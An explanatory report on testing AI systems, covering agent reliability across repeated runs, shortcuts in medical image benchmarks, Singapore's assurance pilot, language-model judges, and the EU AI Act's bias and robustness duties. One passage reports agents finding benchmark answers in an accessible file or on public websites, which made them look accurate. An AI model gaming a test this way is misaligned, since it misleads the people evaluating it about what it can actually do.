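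Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is an agent's tendency to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't discriminate, so its confidence doesn't help staff choose which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, their overall reliability score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well but were more sensitive to rewording. Calibration has improved noticeably, but discrimination on the research tasks has not, and it has worsened in some recent models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the airline tasks, recent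 models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Reliability rises more slowly than accuracy partly because of how the overall reliability score is calculated. In Princeton University's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 17% of tasks but still scores 0.69 for reliability. Its results are consistent partly because it keeps failing, and the robustness measures compare it only with its own poor baseline. The best reliability score is 0.87. A score that starts at 0.69 can't rise as far as accuracy, which rose from 17% to 80%, so the slower rise in reliability is weaker evidence of a plateau than it appears.

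The separate measures are more useful to a company. For the four most accurate agents on the tracker, robustness to rewording is between 0.84 and 0.90, so they succeeded roughly 10% to 16% less often when the instructions were reworded. A company that has tested an agent only with its own neat phrasing should expect a similar drop when customers write in their own words.

Repeated testing also depends on a sound test set-up. Princeton University reports that agents could find some answers to the research tasks in an accessible file or on public websites. The team blocked access to these answers for the final version, because an agent that looks up the answer can seem both accurate and consistent. It also corrected its consistency formula, which had given zero to every task unless all five runs agreed. The study is still limited because it used only one software set-up per benchmark and relied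 on a language model to judge rule violations.

Some applications don't need high consistency. An agent that suggests advertising slogans should offer different ones each time for a person to choose from. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements the more an agent does without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately.

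### Results for the models of autumn 2026

In late November, the newest models on Princeton's tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but other researchers have run repeated tests on later models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 67%. Opus 4.6 solved 285 tasks at least once and 70 of those (25%) every time. Opus 5 solved 401 at least once and 241 of those (60%) every time.

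Reliability improved at least as fast as accuracy for this developer and this kind of work. Other models in the test were much less reliable. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times out of 20 was 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for solving a task in a single attempt and second for solving it 20 times in a row.

The ranking also depends on the type of task. In the coding test *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 15 tasks fully correct in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 9. However, Claude Opus 5.5 got more tasks fully correct at least once (47 against 36). On the audit tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was far more reliable than GPT-6 Astra. A company choosing an agent to handle refunds can therefore learn little from the agent's reliability at coding.

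A small lead in a single run may not be meaningful. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. The researchers ran two more rounds to see whether the ranking would hold.

### Medical questions answered without the picture

Repeating a task can't expose a model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut every time. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked for shortcuts in six models by changing multiple-choice medical exam questions that came with scans or photographs. When they removed the pictures from one set of questions, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. On another set, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

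Some of those questions may be answerable from the text, so the researchers tested GPT-5 on 175 that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. Guessing would score 20%, because each question had five options.

| Change to the questions | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Answers in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong answers replaced with unrelated ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

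Without the picture, GPT-5 scored almost twice as well as guessing, but its score fell when the researchers replaced the wrong answers. The original options must therefore have helped it find the right one. The model may have memorised published questions together with their options, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct when listed alongside certain others. With the picture, unrelated wrong answers made the questions easier.

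The effect of reordering is less certain. After reordering, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the picture and eight more with the picture, but these changes could be mostly chance.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped the picture for one that made a different listed answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. In most robustness tests, such as those with altered road signs, the model should give the same answer when the input changes. Here the correct answer changes too, so the test can detect a model that repeats a memorised answer. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

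GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without pictures, because it often refused to answer. The accuracy score counts a refusal as an error, but a hospital would want a system to refuse to diagnose from a missing scan. The tester has to decide on the right response before scoring the altered cases.

Given these results, a hospital can't treat a high exam score as proof that a model reads scans well. The models don't necessarily ignore the pictures, though, since GPT-5 scored 29 points higher with them.

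Newer models also have weaknesses. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max by changing the stories around medical cases. All four remained good at recognising which cases were urgent. When the researchers introduced contradictions, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases. Both medical studies predate the models of autumn 2026.

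### How companies tested their applications in Singapore

Public benchmark questions rarely match what a company's application does. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed language-model applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks. The participants, about half of them based in Singapore, included banks, hospitals, an airport and software companies. Most of the applications summarised documents, searched company records or extracted data, and only three used a language model to direct an agent's steps. A person reviewed the output in 12 cases.

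Inaccuracy, which here included poor robustness, was a priority in 15 cases, and unfair bias was a priority in five. MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, chose impact ratios by sex and race, the measure that New York requires. The testing firm Resaro introduced missing values and numerical errors into 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant. The company Unique had its investment research assistant tested on questions of varying difficulty and on typing errors.

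Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. Its tester, Softserve, compared the final recommendation with a doctor's. Softserve also checked the facts the model had extracted, then ran them through the fixed decision rules in the medical guideline. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in a step after extraction. A general score for summary quality could miss a serious error, because one missing fact, such as the number of polyps found, can make an otherwise complete summary useless.

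Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Old records were scarce or needed new labels, and confidentiality restricted access to others. In three cases, testers struggled to get repeatable results because the application gave different outputs for the same input.

Most testers used only a few hundred cases, which is too few to detect rare failures. To have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester would need about 92,000 independent prompts. A guest article in the AI Verify Foundation report puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance.

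The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how companies test, not of how many applications did well. A permanent successor opened in July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). By May 2026 the successor had supported tests of 30 applications, and Singapore had announced a scheme to accredit testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026).

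### Language models as judges

A program can check whether an agent changed the right flight, but it can't easily check whether an email is accurate and polite. Most testers in the pilot therefore used a language model as a judge (AI Verify Foundation's report gives their number as 14 in one place and 13 in another). The judge receives the application's output and a specific question, such as whether the email contradicts the client's records.

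A case study from the AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes how PwC tested a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles with two drafts for each, and the two firms created more, including unusual cases. PwC turned the tool's instructions into a checklist, and a judge model assessed whether each draft met each requirement. Human experts scored a subset of the drafts in the same way so PwC could compare their assessments with the judge's.

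To test robustness, PwC had the tool write several drafts from the same inputs. A model converted each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and PwC calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is close to 1 when two texts have similar content. This can detect a draft that is off topic, but it is less suited to detecting small but serious differences. For example, "this fund may rise" and "this fund will rise" would probably score as very similar, although the second makes a promise that the bank forbids.

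The judge also makes mistakes, and its rate of agreement with experts can hide them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a factual error. A judge that approves every draft agrees with the experts 95% of the time, even though it catches none of the errors. A judge that catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 sound drafts agrees with them only slightly more often, 95.2% of the time.

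This second judge flags 78 drafts, so a report based on its verdicts would put the error rate at 7.8% instead of 5%. If the tester knows the judge's true positive rate (80%) and false positive rate (4%), it can correct the figure:

true error rate = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR) = (0.078 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04) = 5%

Experts have to review drafts the judge approved as well as those it flagged, to find out how many errors it misses. A random sample of 100 drafts would contain only about five errors, which is too few to measure the true positive rate. The tester may therefore need to add drafts with known errors.

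Judges save expert time, but the testing still takes a lot of work. PwC spent about 520 hours on the email tool and the bank spent about 100, while the language models cost only a few hundred dollars.

### More tasks or more repetitions

A company with a budget for 500 runs can test 500 tasks once or 100 tasks five times. Results in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) help with the choice. For one agent on 87 tasks, the variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With T tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is:

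√(0.143 ÷ T + 0.040 ÷ (T × K))

Running each of 100 tasks once gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Running each task five times lowers it only to 3.9 points, while running 500 different tasks once each lowers it to 1.9. For the same number of runs, new tasks therefore make an estimate of average performance much more precise than repetitions do.

But a single run can't show whether a success was dependable or lucky. The same agent solved 24 of the 87 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs. A sensible compromise is to run a large set of tasks once and repeat those where an error would cost the most, such as refunds and cancellations. The company should also test each important task in several wordings, preferably taken from real customers, and check that they all mean the same thing.

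*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the runs begin and not combining the measures into one score. An airline could require its agent to complete 95% of refund tasks correctly in all five runs, lose no more than three points of accuracy when customers reword their requests, and never pay a refund without checking the customer's identity. With a combined score, an agent that paid refunds to the wrong people could still score well because its costs were steady and its confidence was well calibrated.

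## The EU AI Act: setting tolerances before the test

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses welfare claims, to choose their measures and thresholds before testing. They must then test the system against those thresholds and find the residual risk acceptable before they sell the system or put it into use. But each developer decides how large a gap in results between groups to tolerate.

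### Systems covered and starting dates

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, welfare and some face recognition. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, as some medical software is, or a safety component of one. The pymetrics and Upstart models would come under Annex III if used in the EU, while a sepsis warning model might count as a medical product. Self-driving cars come mainly under vehicle law, which is due to adopt similar requirements.

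The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which could have made compliance much more expensive.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, so whether a developer can retrain the tool on new data and stay exempt depends on whether regulators treat retraining as significant. A developer might put off releasing a fairer version to keep the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030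 even if their design stays the same.

### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 require

Article 9, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, covers risk management. The developer must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for proper use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The developer must repeat this throughout the system's life, using data collected after the sale. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

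Before selling the system, the developer must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A probabilistic threshold presumably allows some errors, such as requiring a hiring tool to find at least 80% of qualified applicants. That is more workable than Amsterdam's demand for certainty that its welfare model didn't discriminate. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The process has no obvious place for an objection to the system's whole purpose, like the one Amsterdam's welfare panel raised.

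Article 10 requires the developer to examine its training and test data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the system, and must reflect the setting where it will be used, which matters when a developer builds a model in one group of hospitals and sells it to others. The developer must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This requirement might have exposed the problem with the American health algorithm that treated the cost of care as a sign of illness.

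Article 10 doesn't expressly require a bias test of the system's outputs. Article 9 requires one indirectly when discrimination is a foreseeable risk, and a developer of hiring or credit software could hardly claim that it isn't.

Under Article 15, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must withstand attackers who tamper with its training data or feed it inputs designed to mislead it. The developer must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. None of these requirements includes a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions.

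Article 9 requires thresholds for testing in general, so a developer needs them for robustness too. For example, the developer might allow a hiring tool to lose at most two percentage points of accuracy on badly scanned résumés. Applying this limit to each group of applicants separately would be sensible.

### Who has to do what

Most of the testing falls to the developer, which the Act calls the provider.

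| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check data, test the system, write the technical documentation | Assess the effect on fundamental rights, if it is a public body, a lender scoring individuals or one of certain others |
| Instructions | Write them, including the system's accuracy and limits | Follow them |
| During use | Collect and review data on performance | Monitor the system, assign people to oversee it, and use suitable input data where it controls them |
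| Bias testing | Required, through Articles 9 and 10 | Allowed, but not specifically required |

The last row leaves a gap in testing. Suppose a developer tests a hiring tool at a decision threshold of 60 and an employer uses 75. The difference between groups may be much larger at 75, but the employer has no express duty to measure it. A developer that lets customers choose the threshold should therefore test the whole range it allows.

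The law can also treat a deployer as the developer, for example when an employer turns a general-purpose chatbot into a résumé screener. Under the amended Act, the company that first supplied the system must then tell the employer about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and give the employer access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

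### The draft standards on risk and bias

Technical standards are meant to turn these general duties into procedures. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but manufacturers that rely on a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law, according to a Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman.

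CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and keep a written test plan, but it sets no acceptable levels. It also excludes risks to the organisation itself, so a lender following it would count the harm to a wrongly refused applicant but not its own losses on bad loans.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is more specific. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its main steps. The developer identifies the groups at risk, starting with the categories in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses and justifies a measure of bias, then sets its tolerance before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

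The next table compares the legal duties with those in the drafts, which would bind only a developer that chose to follow the standards.

| Step | AI Act | Draft standards |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the data for bias | Required | Required |
| Test the outputs for bias | Required indirectly | Required |
| Fix the measure and tolerance before testing | Required | Required, with reasons for the measure |
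| Record the choices | Required | Required, in the bias profile |
| Test for bias in real-world outcomes | General monitoring required | Recommended |
| Keep the gap below a set figure | No figure set | The developer sets the figure |

Making tests of real-world outcomes optional is a weakness. A developer could follow every compulsory step in the draft and still miss disparities like those in the pymetrics models, which researchers found only in real applications.

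Neither standard is final. CEN and CENELEC finished a draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, shows that the public could comment on a later version in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The bias draft opened for comment in October, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a November edition.

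If national standards bodies vote for a draft at this stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a second formal vote, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The Commission must still assess each standard before citing it. The first standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

### Testing a five-point tolerance

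Suppose a developer of a hiring tool decides that the true positive rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. If 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women applied, a tool at that limit would reject 50 more of one sex than of the other.

The developer tests the tool on 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women, and it recommends 160 of each. The measured gap is zero. For a true positive rate p and n qualified people in each group, the 95% margin on the gap is:

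1.96 × √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n] = 1.96 × √[2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200] ≈ 7.8 percentage points

The true gap could therefore plausibly be as large as 7.8 points in either direction. The test found no sign of bias, but it didn't show that the tool meets the five-point limit.

According to Napolitano, the draft standard requires developers to show that a system is acceptable, whereas an ordinary significance test presumes it is until there is evidence otherwise. With 200 people per group, such a test would miss a true gap of eight points about half the time. If the developer must instead show that the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within five points of zero, no result from a sample of this size can pass.

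| Qualified people per group | 95% margin | Largest measured gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.8 points | None |
| 490 | 5.0 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |

Even 490 people per group is too few in practice, because a tool with no true gap will rarely produce a measured gap of exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing, such a tool needs to be tested on about 1,350 qualified people per group, and a tool with a true gap of two points needs about 2,800. If only 40% of applicants are qualified, finding 1,350 qualified people takes nearly 3,400 applicants per group, and someone has to establish which of them are qualified.

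Extra data on the larger group can't make up for a shortage of data on the smaller one. Even with unlimited data on men, the developer would need about 250 qualified women to bring the margin down to five points. The developer may never find that many qualified people from a small religious minority, or that many qualified disabled women.

A developer with little data therefore has a reason to choose a wide tolerance. With a ten-point tolerance and its sample of 200 per group, its system could pass with a measured gap of up to 2.2 points. Fixing the tolerance in advance doesn't prevent this. Developers also test their systems repeatedly while building them, so they may still choose a limit they already expect to meet. A reviewer should ask whether the tolerance reflects the harm to applicants, and whether the final test used data that wasn't used in earlier tests.

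### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare ethnic groups, a developer needs to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for.

The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

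The 2026 amendments moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to developers of other AI systems. The permission already applies, so developers can use it to prepare for the high-risk rules. Article 4a expressly does not oblige the newly added organisations to look for bias. According to National Law Review, EU data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary, with clear limits and robust safeguards.

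The conditions on using sensitive data could make large tests difficult. A developer that can answer its question with a name-swap test, which uses invented applicants, can't use sensitive data, because the conditions allow it only when other data won't do. If the developer needs data on real applicants, employers usually hold it, and the ban on sharing may stop several employers from pooling sensitive data to reach 1,350 people per group. Deleting the data protects privacy but may force the developer to collect it again before testing the next version. Applicants can still decline to state their ethnic origin, which left large gaps in New York's audits.

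The standards offer little help here. James Davenport, who leads the group drafting the bias standard, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) that the group wasn't standardising the permission, partly because the committee lacked earlier work and specific knowledge. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### The dispute over self-assessment

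Developers will assess most Annex III systems themselves. According to the European Union's amending regulation, only biometric systems on that list currently involve outside assessors. A developer can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system.

Napolitano objects that this lets companies decide what counts as fair. A hiring tool can have equal true positive rates across groups and still fail the US four-fifths rule. The developer can defend either measure, and whether the tool passes depends on which one the developer chooses.

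The scope of the bias standard may give developers further discretion. DIN summarises it as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the Act. A company could argue that the test doesn't cover a disparity it hasn't listed as unwanted, although discrimination law would still apply.

Affected people have no right to know in advance which measure and tolerance the developer chose, because the bias profile goes only to the authorities. Napolitano cites Facebook's job advertisements as a case that became known only because outsiders investigated. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics 6% of the time. French and Dutch equality bodies found the system discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected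 the French decision and had argued that its algorithms are meant to show an advertisement to the people most interested in it.

Defenders of the Act's approach can point out that no single tolerance would suit every use. A five-point gap might be tolerable in a tool that suggests training courses but unacceptable in one that triggers home visits. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, see clear benefits in leaving technical detail to standards bodies, which can adapt faster than lawmakers. But they doubt that these bodies have the legitimacy to settle questions about fairness, and warn that the standards could be too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of AI systems they cover.

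Another argument for self-assessment is that requiring outside assessment of every hiring and credit system would add expense, and the EU is already behind in setting up its assessment framework. Outside auditors also don't guarantee a good test. In New York, an auditor generated applicants' scores with random numbers.

Regulators also have more access than the critics' case might suggest. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, when they need it for their work. That authority must request the documents from the developer or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating a hiring tool could therefore read its bias profile and question the chosen tolerance. But it would first need a reason to investigate, and a rejected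 applicant who can't see the test results may have no grounds for a complaint.

Publication would address much of this problem without outside assessment of every system. The EU makes developers set a limit on the gap but lets them keep it from the public. New York requires employers to publish their results, though it sets no limit. A developer could publish the groups it tested, its measure, its tolerance, and the measured gap with its margin of error, without releasing anyone's personal data. Applicants and employers could then see that a test with a 7.8-point margin of error had not shown with any confidence that the system met a five-point limit.
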